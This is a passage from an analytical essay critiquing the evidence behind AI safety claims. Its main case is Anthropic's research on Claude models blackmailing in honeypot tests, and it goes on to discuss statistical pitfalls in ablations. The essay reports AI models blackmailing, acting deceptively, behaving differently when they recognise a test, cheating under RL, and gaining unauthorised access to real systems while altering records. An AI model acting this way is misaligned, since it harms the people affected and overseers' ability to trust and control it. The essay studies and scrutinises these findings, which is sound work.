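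The team is less sure why the stories work. Many of the later stories showed characters with good "mental health", such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. But the team says any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. Stories with the same themes but human characters would also have been a useful comparison.

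Kutasov and colleagues offer science fiction in the training data as the most likely source of the blackmail. Press coverage presented this explanation as more settled than the evidence allows. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company had traced the behaviour to those stories. Training on good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories hadn't caused it. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without the science fiction, which would cost far more.

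### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

Improvements from early training are of little use if later training removes them, so Kutasov and colleagues tested whether they survive RL. They prepared four versions of a small Haiku-class model, then trained each with RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. Before RL, the baseline had only generic chat and agent training. The second version was trained on the constitution documents and then given the same generic training. The other two were also trained on the documents, followed by higher-quality conversations, which were about harmlessness for one version and Claude's values for the other.

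The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout RL, so the harmlessness training didn't simply let the baseline catch up. The ablation is well designed because the baseline and the second version differed only in the documents, so comparing them isolates the documents' effect.

Anthropic's RL run used only harmlessness environments, so it doesn't show what happens to Claude's behaviour under RL that rewards success at coding and other tasks. That kind of training is a more likely threat to good behaviour because it can reward a model for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encouraged it. The same gap weakens their case against the hypothesis that capabilities training produced the blackmail. They cite the improvement during RL as evidence against it, but RL on harmlessness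 environments alone provides little evidence about the effects of capabilities training.

The four versions also can't show whether a company needs every component, because none had the higher-quality conversations without the documents. The team concludes that the improvements from documents, conversations and RL "stack on top of each other", and the experiment supports this for components added in that order. Yet 3 million tokens of advice had already brought Sonnet 4's honeypot rate down to about 1%. A developer deciding whether to generate 300 million tokens of documents would want to know how much they add when the model is already trained on the advice data.

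In a separate experiment, the team changed the RL environments, which were mostly chats in which a user made a harmful request. The team left the requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Mixing in the new environments made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the comparison as described can't separate their effects.

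### Where the summary is stronger than the results

The introduction to the technical post says that the difficult advice data reduced agentic misalignment "to zero", but the body implies a rate of about 1%, because it reports that removing the final rewrite gives 19%, which is 19 times the rate for the full pipeline. Rounding may explain the difference, or the introduction may refer to only one of the three tests. The difference between misbehaving in 1% of trials and never misbehaving is important, particularly if companies use the model millions of times.

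The introduction and the body differ more in their wording about the tools. According to the introduction, training in the altered environments "substantially reduced" misalignment, while the body describes a "small but significant improvement in the rate at which the model improves". A model that improves faster may still end up at the same point as a slower one. Anthropic uses the more cautious wording in the public post and doesn't repeat the statement about zero, but it omits the pipeline ablation and the section on limitations.

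Both discrepancies make the findings sound stronger, and both come from researchers who had all the results and reported most of them in detail. Readers can notice the discrepancies only because they can compare the post's introduction with its body. If Anthropic had put the sentence about tools in a system card by itself, nobody outside the company would have known that the improvement was small.

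### From the experiments to the released models

Anthropic's public post begins by saying that every Claude model released since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that it never blackmails.

This is a comparison between releases, not an ablation. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic changed its safety training using the methods in the post along with "more prosaic improvements" to data, RL environments and rewards. They don't report training a version of any released model without the new methods. The experiments on Sonnet 4 make it likely that those methods contributed a good deal to the reduction in blackmail.

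Haiku 4.5 is also an odd place to start the count. It and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the honeypots. The team came to regard this approach as risky because it can hide misalignment without removing it. Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk. Anthropic reported at its release that it took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 prompts, yet Kutasov and colleagues say it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

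Anthropic put little weight on the score when it released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. In the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the company declined to report full results because the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. The company described an almost perfect rate of good behaviour, with "a handful of edge cases" that went badly. This may be compatible with the later claim of a perfect score, since the suite also included attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, and the bad cases may not have involved blackmail. But the public post does not mention that Anthropic had once considered these results too unreliable to publish in full.

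Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain all of the progress. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour sometimes increased, but never above the level of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Models have also changed across the industry. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the published scenarios on a very small scale, and no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI took the harmful action. A perfect score on the original test therefore no longer distinguishes Anthropic's training from that of its competitors.

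Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do. They also warn that other companies may get different results because of details the post doesn't record, and that Claude might still take harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

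Their warning about coverage has turned out to be justified. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog acknowledges the progress on blackmail but describes simulations in which agents altered records or hid a code change. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models, deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The training may well have had the effects on blackmail, sabotage and framing that the ablations indicate, and still have left this problem in place.

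## Could the difference be chance or an unfair comparison?

Some of the differences in Anthropic's blackmail research are much too large to be due to chance. Chance might explain smaller ones, such as the fall from 22% to 15% after training on scenarios that resembled the tests. The test prompts, or the answers the model happened to give, may have favoured one version, or one of the training runs may have turned out better or worse than the same recipe usually does. Even a real difference can mislead if the researchers put more effort into the new method than into the baseline.

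### Chance in the prompts and answers

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and agree to it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests of four small models on 876 harmful prompts. The researchers asked every prompt under 20 settings, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts under different settings, such as a refusal under one and partial compliance under another.

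The choice of prompts adds more chance, because a test includes only a few of the situations it is meant to represent. The standard error measures the combined effect. It is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that an unlimited test would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for language models. If one version misbehaves in a share p₁ of n₁ independent trials, and the other in a share p₂ of n₂ trials, the standard error of the difference is:

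SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. If the researchers repeated the test many times, the measured difference would fall within that margin of the true difference about 95% of the time.

Readers need the number of trials to judge whether chance could explain the difference between two percentages. Suppose that Anthropic's 22% and 15% each came from 100 trials, a number invented for illustration. The 7-point difference would have a standard error of 5.5 points and a 95% margin of error of 10.7 points, so the true effect could be a large improvement, nothing, or a slight worsening. With 1,000 trials each, also an invented number, the margin would shrink to 3.4 points, and chance in the prompts and answers would no longer be a good explanation for the difference.

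Researchers can shrink the margin without running more trials. When both versions face the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt. If the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts, a hard set of prompts hurts both, and much of the luck cancels out:

SE (paired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r )

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and r is the correlation between the two versions' scores. If r is 0.5, the margin for 100 trials falls from 10.7 points to 7.6, which is still too wide to establish a 7-point difference.

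Related prompts make the margin of error larger. The simple formula assumes that every trial is independent, but many tests include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. Honeypot evaluations are prone to the same problem, because researchers can run one scenario many times with small changes. A thousand runs of a blackmail scenario give a very precise estimate of how often a model blackmails in that scenario, but much less information about how it behaves in others. If related prompts tripled the margin in the example with 1,000 trials, it would be about 10 points, and the 7-point difference could again be due to chance.

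This kind of chance can greatly affect scores on tests of mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used in testing. On small tests, the standard deviation of a model's score was 5 to 15 points. One popular test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score on that test by up to 8 points.

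Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested models whose developers had reported improvements from RL. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the re-test, one of these models scored 28.9% on the 30-problem test, and the model it was trained from scored 28.7%. Most of the other RL improvements to the same starting model were also too small to distinguish from chance, or largely disappeared on a newer set of problems. But one RL-trained model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% on the 30-problem test and beat the starting model across several tests. Gains from supervised fine-tuning also generally held up.

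Safety tests usually have more than 30 prompts, so this problem should affect them less. The company can also fix it just by running the test again.

### Chance in the training run

Testing on more prompts measures one trained model more precisely. But an ablation claim is about a training recipe, and the same recipe produces a somewhat different model each time it is run with a different seed. The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and, in RL, which outputs the model tries. These choices sometimes affect the finished model's safety score.

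Let s be the standard deviation of the misbehaviour rate across training runs, and k the number of runs of each version. The standard error of the difference becomes:

SE = √( 2s²/k + SE(test)² )

SE(test) is the standard error from sampling prompts and answers. A company can make it as small as it likes by testing more, but this doesn't change the other term.

Suppose training runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, another invented figure, and Anthropic trained each version once. With 100 trials per version, the margin on the 7-point difference would be 17.5 points. With 1,000 trials it would be 14.3, and with a million it would still be 13.9. The table shows how the margin depends on the variation between runs and the number of runs, assuming the company tests each model enough to make the error from prompts and answers negligible.

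| Standard deviation between runs | Margin with 1 run of each version | Margin with 4 runs of each | Margin with 10 runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | ±2.8 points | ±1.4 points | ±0.9 points |
| 3 points | ±8.3 points | ±4.2 points | ±2.6 points |
| 5 points | ±13.9 points | ±6.9 points | ±4.4 points |

If a company trained each version once, a 7-point difference is within the margin whenever the standard deviation between runs is more than about 2.5 points. The margins in the table are also slightly too narrow, because they are calculated as if the company knew the standard deviation. A company that has to estimate it from a few runs should use a wider margin.

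Even a narrow confidence interval doesn't account for variation between training runs if it is based on one trained model's answers. This problem doesn't arise for safeguards that a company can switch on and off, such as OpenAI's confirmation policy, because the same trained model can be tested with and without them.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

RL researchers documented the problem before companies were using RL to train chatbots. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same method. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every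 deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

The problem also occurs outside RL. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) studied five deep-learning tasks and found that data sampling, the network's starting weights and the choice of training settings all markedly affected results.

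For language models, how much results vary between training runs depends heavily on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs on each of several language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.3 points on one task and 4.3 points on another. A company therefore can't assume that the variation it measures on one test applies to all the others.

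The most direct evidence on safety scores comes from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instructions and answers, which tends to weaken a model's refusals. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different seeds, then gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in how the models generated answers, but the models also differed at temperature zero, which removes that randomness.

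Fraser and colleagues nevertheless found that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination they tried. One run would have been enough to show the direction of this effect, though its estimate of the size could have been off by several points. One run would have been much less reliable for judging the effect of temperature. Raising the temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one model might have concluded otherwise.

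Small side effects of alignment training are even harder to measure. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a training step that was meant to adjust the style of a model's responses but also seemed to increase stereotyped answers. The researchers trained the model with three seeds, and all three runs showed an increase, of 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest, and only the largest was clearly different from zero on its own. The researchers concluded that they should report a range rather than the value from a single run.

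*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, separates the two kinds of chance in an ablation of training data. Researchers trained five models on a dataset in which 1.21% of the material was unsafe and five on a dataset with no unsafe material. Each model generated 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds. The training seed explained only 6% of the variation in how often images were unsafe among the models trained with unsafe material, but 55% among those trained without it. So removing a component can also change how much results vary from run to run, and a company that repeats only one version may underestimate the noise in the other.

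The difference between the datasets remains even with a wider margin of error. The 95% range for unsafe images was 21.5% to 22.1% with the unsafe material in the dataset and 16.7% to 18.8% without it. The second range is about as wide as it would be if all 25 measurements were independent, but they came from only five trained models. Accounting for this widens it to roughly 15% to 20.5%, still below the first range.

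Other alignment experiments have produced effects much larger than the variation between runs. *DACE* (2026) presents a method that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The researchers ran it with three seeds and compared it with three runs of a rival method, MAGIC. The differences in the main safety scores were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds. The methods also differed slightly in how well the models followed instructions and answered harmless requests, but the researchers dismissed those differences as noise. They repeated the training for only one 7-billion-parameter model, so most of their other tables are based on single runs.

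In other work, readers have to look for signs of the variation themselves. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a set of rules, then tested whether they followed the rules when breaking them was cheaper. Their control models saw only unrelated text. Each result is based on 3,000 decisions but only one training seed, because the team found that retraining took much more compute than re-testing.

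Four of the control models started from the same 27-billion-parameter model but saw different amounts of unrelated text. As the amount increased from 5 million to 190 million tokens, they followed the rules in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of decisions. Sampling error over 3,000 decisions is only about 2 points either way. The figures fall and then rise, so variation between runs is a likely explanation, though one run at each amount isn't enough to rule out a real effect of the extra text.

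With 190 million tokens, the model trained on the rules followed them 75% of the time, 32 points more than its control. That gap is much bigger than the one between the controls, so a reader can trust this result more than the one with 5 million tokens. There the difference was only 8 points (48% compared with 40%), which could easily be noise.

The largest variation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a language-model study, was in reasoning scores. Researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same data and settings, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change they tested. The low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so much of the gap may reflect formatting. Safety tests can have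 similar problems, for instance when a program has to find the model's final decision in a long response.

These studies suggest that the standard deviation between runs is often between a fraction of a point and 4 or 5 points, so the 5 points in the worked example is at the high end of that range. The estimates are rough. For example, a standard deviation of 4.4 estimated from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 to 28. None of the studies involved a frontier model, and runs may vary more or less at that scale.

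On this evidence, the fall from 22% to 15% could be chance if Anthropic trained each version only once, even if it used thousands of prompts. This barely weakens the main argument of the blackmail research, because Kutasov and Jermyn's team presented the improvement as disappointingly small. Their larger differences are less likely to be due to chance. The team had to train new models to repeat some of the comparisons with equal numbers of transcripts, and the similar results make luck a less likely explanation.

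### Baselines that get less effort

Repeating the runs can't correct an unfair comparison. If the baseline has poor training settings, it will do worse than the new method with every seed, and the consistent results will look reassuring.

Unfair comparisons often happen without any intention to mislead. Every training run needs a learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model's weights. A rate that is too high or too low produces a worse model. Researchers who invent a method usually try many settings to get it working, then compare it with a baseline whose settings they copied from an older paper. The measured improvement combines the effect of the method with the effect of the extra tuning.

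Machine-learning researchers have known about this problem for years. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticised papers for crediting a new design with gains that came from tuning. Melis and colleagues (2017) found that an old type of language model, once properly tuned, beat several newer ones. Lucic and colleagues (2017) found that most of the image generators they compared could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. Musgrave and colleagues (2020) reported that methods for measuring the similarity of images had improved only marginally over years of apparent progress. Narang and colleagues (2021) tested proposed changes to the transformer, the standard design for language models, in one shared codebase and found that most made little difference.

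Even the choice of software can weaken a baseline. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of one RL algorithm on the same task, with the same network size, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. A new algorithm could easily beat the third implementation and still do worse than the first.

#### The optimiser comparisons

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent study, and it covers optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. AdamW has been the standard optimiser for language models for years, and many papers have claimed that a newer one trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The study compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

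They first examined the AdamW settings that several of the earlier papers had taken from OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3. On a small model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore have appeared to double training speed without being any better than AdamW.

Wen and colleagues then tuned every optimiser by the same procedure. They took one setting at a time, tried a list of values, and kept a change if it reduced the model's prediction error by more than a fixed amount. They went through all the settings repeatedly until no change helped, and did this separately for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For larger models, where a full search would have cost too much, they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. To express each result as a speedup, they estimated how much data AdamW would need to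 match the other optimiser:

speedup = data AdamW would need ÷ data the other optimiser used

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. The advantage shrank as models got larger, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speed advantage no longer improved the average score on ten standard tests, which was 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon, one of the best alternatives.

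The paper introducing the optimiser Soap claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, one of the more modest claims. It was also one of the few papers whose researchers had tuned the baseline separately, and Wen and colleagues found its claim the closest to what they measured. This is only one example, but it suggests that knowing how much effort went into the baseline can help a reader judge a claim.

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use identical settings. For example, the best value for weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion but about 0.1 for AdamW, so using either value for both would handicap one of them. Tuning the baseline isn't always enough either. The developers of Sophia, another optimiser, chose the best learning rate for AdamW in their own code, but the code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best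 rate unusually low. With the data properly shuffled, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia for models under half a billion parameters.

#### When the new method is the one with poor settings

Unequal tuning can also make a good method look useless. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the finding that the new optimisers' advantage fades with model size. They argue that these optimisers need different adjustments to their settings as models grow, and that tuning the largest models directly is usually impractical. After deriving rules for these adjustments, they found that Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they used the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

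Small tuning errors have such large effects partly because language models improve slowly with extra computing power. According to Qiu and colleagues, a 2% change in a model's prediction error can correspond to a 40% change in the computing power needed to reach that error.

The two teams still disagree about whether the advantage at around 1.2 billion parameters is 1.1 times or 1.4 times, but neither found anything close to the doubling that many earlier papers had claimed. A company deciding whether to adopt a new optimiser would be right to expect some benefit, but not to rely on the earlier papers' figures.

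#### Unequal effort in alignment research

These studies measured training speed, and there is no comparable study of alignment techniques. But alignment researchers make at least as many choices. Besides the learning rate, they choose the instructions for generating examples, the rules for filtering them, the amount of data, and the rewards. A team that spends months improving one dataset and an afternoon on the alternative will probably find that the first works better.

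In the blackmail research, Kutasov and colleagues put some effort into the baseline, though less than into the new data. They tried filtering the ordinary responses with a judge model and with scores from the model that Anthropic trains to predict which responses people prefer. The second filter did worse, so the published comparison uses the better of two baselines. The team tried more than two instructions for the improved responses, and this imbalance may have slightly exaggerated the benefit of those responses.

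Removing a component can also make the old settings unsuitable. If a company removes a dataset, the model trains on less text and may need a different learning rate or more passes through the remaining data. Baines and colleagues partly addressed this by giving their control models the same amount of training on unrelated text. A company could also search for good settings for both versions, with the same number of attempts for each. Without that search, the ablation shows only how much worse the model gets if the company removes the component and changes nothing else.

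### The cost of repeating a run

Companies can reply that a frontier training run is too expensive to repeat. Bouthillier and colleagues called a full set of repeated comparisons "prohibitively expensive" even for the much smaller systems of 2021. Academic teams face the same limit. *SHARD* (2026) describes a safety training method tested on seven models, which the researchers could not afford to retrain with several seeds each. Instead, they took two of the trained models and sampled five answers from each to each of 50 prompts. The results varied by only a few points, but the researchers acknowledged that this could not replace retraining.

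The objection is strong for techniques that change pretraining and much weaker for those applied later. Wen and colleagues cite the language model DeepSeek V3, for which pretraining accounted for more than 95% of the training cost. A company testing a post-training technique can save the model just before that stage and repeat only what follows. RL has become a bigger part of training since then, so the saving may now be smaller. Repeating a short stage of supervised fine-tuning should still cost very little compared with the whole run.

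Baines and colleagues similarly repeated the last stage of fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter model, starting from the same saved model each time. This measures variation from the last stage but not from earlier ones. That may be acceptable to a company that has only one pretrained model and wants to know what to do with it next.

A company can also train its baseline several times and compare each technique it tries with those same runs. Suppose again that runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company already has a good estimate of that standard deviation, training the baseline five times and the new version once reduces the margin from 13.9 points to 10.7.

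Smaller models are another option. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of open models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five small sizes. The researchers found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. Ten runs are enough to show whether an occasional run goes badly wrong, which a company with two or three runs could easily miss. The amount of variation may be different in a much larger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* suggests that in models that use only some of their "experts" for each piece of text, the choice of experts might amplify small differences between runs.

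The number of runs a company needs depends mainly on the size of the effect. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would need about eight runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, and about 32 for a difference of 3.5 points, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. If the standard deviation were 2 points, two runs of each version would be roughly enough to detect the 7-point difference. A few runs of a small model can therefore establish that a technique has a large effect on that model and give a rough idea of how much noise to expect, but not establish a difference of 1 or 2 points unless training is unusually stable.

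They also can't show whether one particular frontier run was lucky. That matters little for deciding whether to release the model, because the company can test that model as often as it likes. It matters more when the company credits a technique with the improvement and plans to rely on that technique for the next model, which will come from a different run.

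## How much can selective reporting inflate a result?

Repeated training runs help readers only if the company publishes the results of all of them. Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of how they came out. A company that trains 20 versions of a model and describes only the best may report an accurate number and still mislead readers. None of the eight company statements in the earlier table gives safety results for versions the company tried and dropped, so readers can't tell how many there were.

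The mathematician Charles Babbage described selective reporting in 1830 and called it "cooking". *The psychology of experimental psychologists* quotes his account of scientists who make many observations and keep only those that agree. Babbage was writing about deliberate deception, but honest researchers can produce the same distortion.

### The best of 20 useless variants

Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a safety dataset, none of which has any effect. It compares each with the baseline and counts the version as a success if the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level. Here that means a useless version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

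P(at least one false success) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a company independently tests 20 useless versions of a technique, each with a 5% chance of passing as an improvement, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "success" to write about. Many standard tests split the 5% equally between improvements and deteriorations, which lowers the 64% to 40%. Comparing all 20 versions with a single baseline model also lowers it, because the results are no longer independent. If luck in the training runs is the only source of error, the 64% becomes about 34%. But the false successes then tend to come in groups, since an unlucky baseline makes several useless versions look good at once.

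The size of the inflation depends on how much scores vary by chance. If that variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N equally good versions will beat their true score by an average of:

inflation = σ × e(N)

Here e(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 20 draws it is about 1.87, so with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 versions looks on average about 9.3 points better than it is.

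| Useless versions tried | Chance of at least one false success | Average inflation of the best if σ is 2 points | Average inflation of the best if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 64% | 3.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 50 | 92% | 4.5 points | 11.2 points |

Even a small search can inflate a result, because the first few attempts add the most. If σ is 5, going from one version to five inflates the best score by 5.8 points, and going from 20 to 50 adds only another 1.9.

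In Anthropic's blackmail research, the best of at least eight instructions for generating responses beat the baseline by 12 points. By chance, the best of eight useless instructions would appear to beat the baseline by about 3 points if σ were 2, and by about 7 points if σ were 5. Both are well short of 12, although an unusually lucky result could come close if σ were 5.

A company can remove the inflation by using the first set of results only to choose a version, then running a fresh test of that version and reporting the second result. A useless version that got a 9-point lead by luck will have no lead on average the second time, because the luck doesn't carry over.

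The second test has to repeat whatever varied by chance in the first. New prompts are enough if the company only wants to know how safe the winning model is, but to attribute the result to the dataset, it has to train the model on that dataset again with a new seed.

In practice, some versions probably are better than others, and picking the best one brings a real gain along with the inflation. If the true effects also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the share of the winner's apparent lead over the average version that survives a fresh test is, on average:

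share that survives = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 5 points, the best of 20 versions will appear 13.2 points better than the average version, and about 6.6 points of that gap will be real. If τ is zero, none of the gap will be real. If the company runs the fresh test, it doesn't need to estimate either number, and readers of that result don't need to know how many versions it tried earlier. The problem returns only if the company retests several versions and again reports the best.

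### Many analyses of one experiment

Researchers can also get many chances at a positive result from one experiment. They have to decide which measure to emphasise, which cases to exclude and when to stop collecting data, and each decision may change the result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. For each kind of choice, they simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, most with 20 people in each group, and counted how often a researcher free to choose would find at least one result significant at the 5% level.

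| Choice left open | False-positive rate | A similar choice in an alignment ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% | Report whichever of two honesty tests improved |
| Add 10 people to each group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% | Run more prompts only when the first result is disappointing |
| Adjust for gender, or don't | 11.7% | Adjust for the length of responses, or don't |
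| Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% | Try three amounts of data and compare whichever two differ |
| All four choices | 60.7% | All of these together |

The right-hand column is only an analogy, and the rates for a real ablation could be higher or lower. The choices are much more harmful in combination, and a stricter threshold only partly solves the problem. When all four choices were available, 21.5% of the simulated experiments still gave a result significant at the 1% level.

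Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment that appeared to show the impossible result that hearing a song makes people younger. In their first description, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. Those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, after adjusting for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040). Later in the paper, the researchers explain how they got this result. They had tested 34 students and used a third song, asked about many other things, and checked the results after every ten or so participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

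These results show how easily false positives can arise, not how often they do. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles nevertheless cited Simmons and colleagues to suggest that a high share of psychology's published findings were false. Estimating that share also requires knowing how often researchers use their freedom and how many of the effects they study are real.

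For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec emailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. The survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices. To encourage honesty, the researchers offered some respondents a larger donation to a charity of their choice if a scoring method rated their answers as more truthful.

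In that group, 66.5% admitted to leaving out some of a study's outcome measures, 58.0% to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if the results were significant, and 50.0% to selectively reporting studies that "worked". Only 1.7% admitted to falsifying data. Those who admitted to a practice mostly thought it defensible, with an average rating of 1.70 on a scale where 1 meant "possibly" and 2 meant "yes".

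The figures need some care because only 36% of the psychologists responded, and the survey counted someone who had left out a measure once in a long career the same as someone who did it in every paper. In a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, John and colleagues found that 64% of admissions were to doing something only "once or twice". Still, many ordinary researchers evidently leave out results without thinking of it as misconduct. Bell and Kampman suggest a similar survey of machine-learning researchers, which they say would be easy to run.

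### The garden of forking paths

A result can be inflated even when the researcher runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain that the details of an analysis often depend on the data. The researcher looks at the results and chooses one sensible comparison to test, but would have chosen a different, equally sensible one if the data had been different. The 5% error rate no longer applies, because it assumes the researcher would have tested the same thing whatever the data looked like.

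Gelman (2014), *Questions about "Too Good to Be True"*, gives as one example a study of the colours that women wear. The researchers had a general hypothesis from the start, and their analysis was consistent with it. But they could have counted different colours, excluded different people or compared different groups, and they hadn't committed to one analysis in advance.

The same thing could easily happen with an alignment technique. Suppose a team trains a model on documents about honesty and expects it to deceive people less. The overall deception rate hardly moves, but deception falls in scenarios where the model uses tools. The team reasons that tools make the stakes clearer, and reports that the documents reduce deception by agents. If the rate had fallen only in ordinary conversation, the team could have reasoned that the documents were written for conversation and reported that drop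 instead. The technique had several ways to appear successful, even though nobody tried 20 analyses or hid anything.

Inflating a result doesn't require bad intent, which is why Gelman prefers "forking paths" to terms that suggest cheating. In a 2018 post, *People are missing the point on Wansink*, about a food researcher found to have committed misconduct, he worries that talk of misdeeds leads critics to accuse honest scientists unfairly, and leads scientists who know they are honest to conclude that their methods must be fine. The second concern applies to AI companies too. A reader can be sure that a company's safety researchers are honest and still doubt that they would have gotten the same result if they had fixed the analysis beforehand.

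*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) measured how far honest choices can differ. The researchers gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts, the same records on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams knew that others were analysing the same data, and they did not need to find an effect to publish.

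The 29 teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2.93 means the odds of a red card were almost three times as high for players with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables, such as a player's position. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the differences.

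*One data set, many analysts* criticises the question about referees as too vague, because it doesn't specify which players to consider or whether to adjust for factors such as league and position. Some of the teams may therefore have correctly answered different questions, which would make the spread in their answers weaker evidence of error. This doesn't help a reader who sees only one of the 29 answers, and a company's statement that training made a model "more honest" is at least as vague as the referee question.

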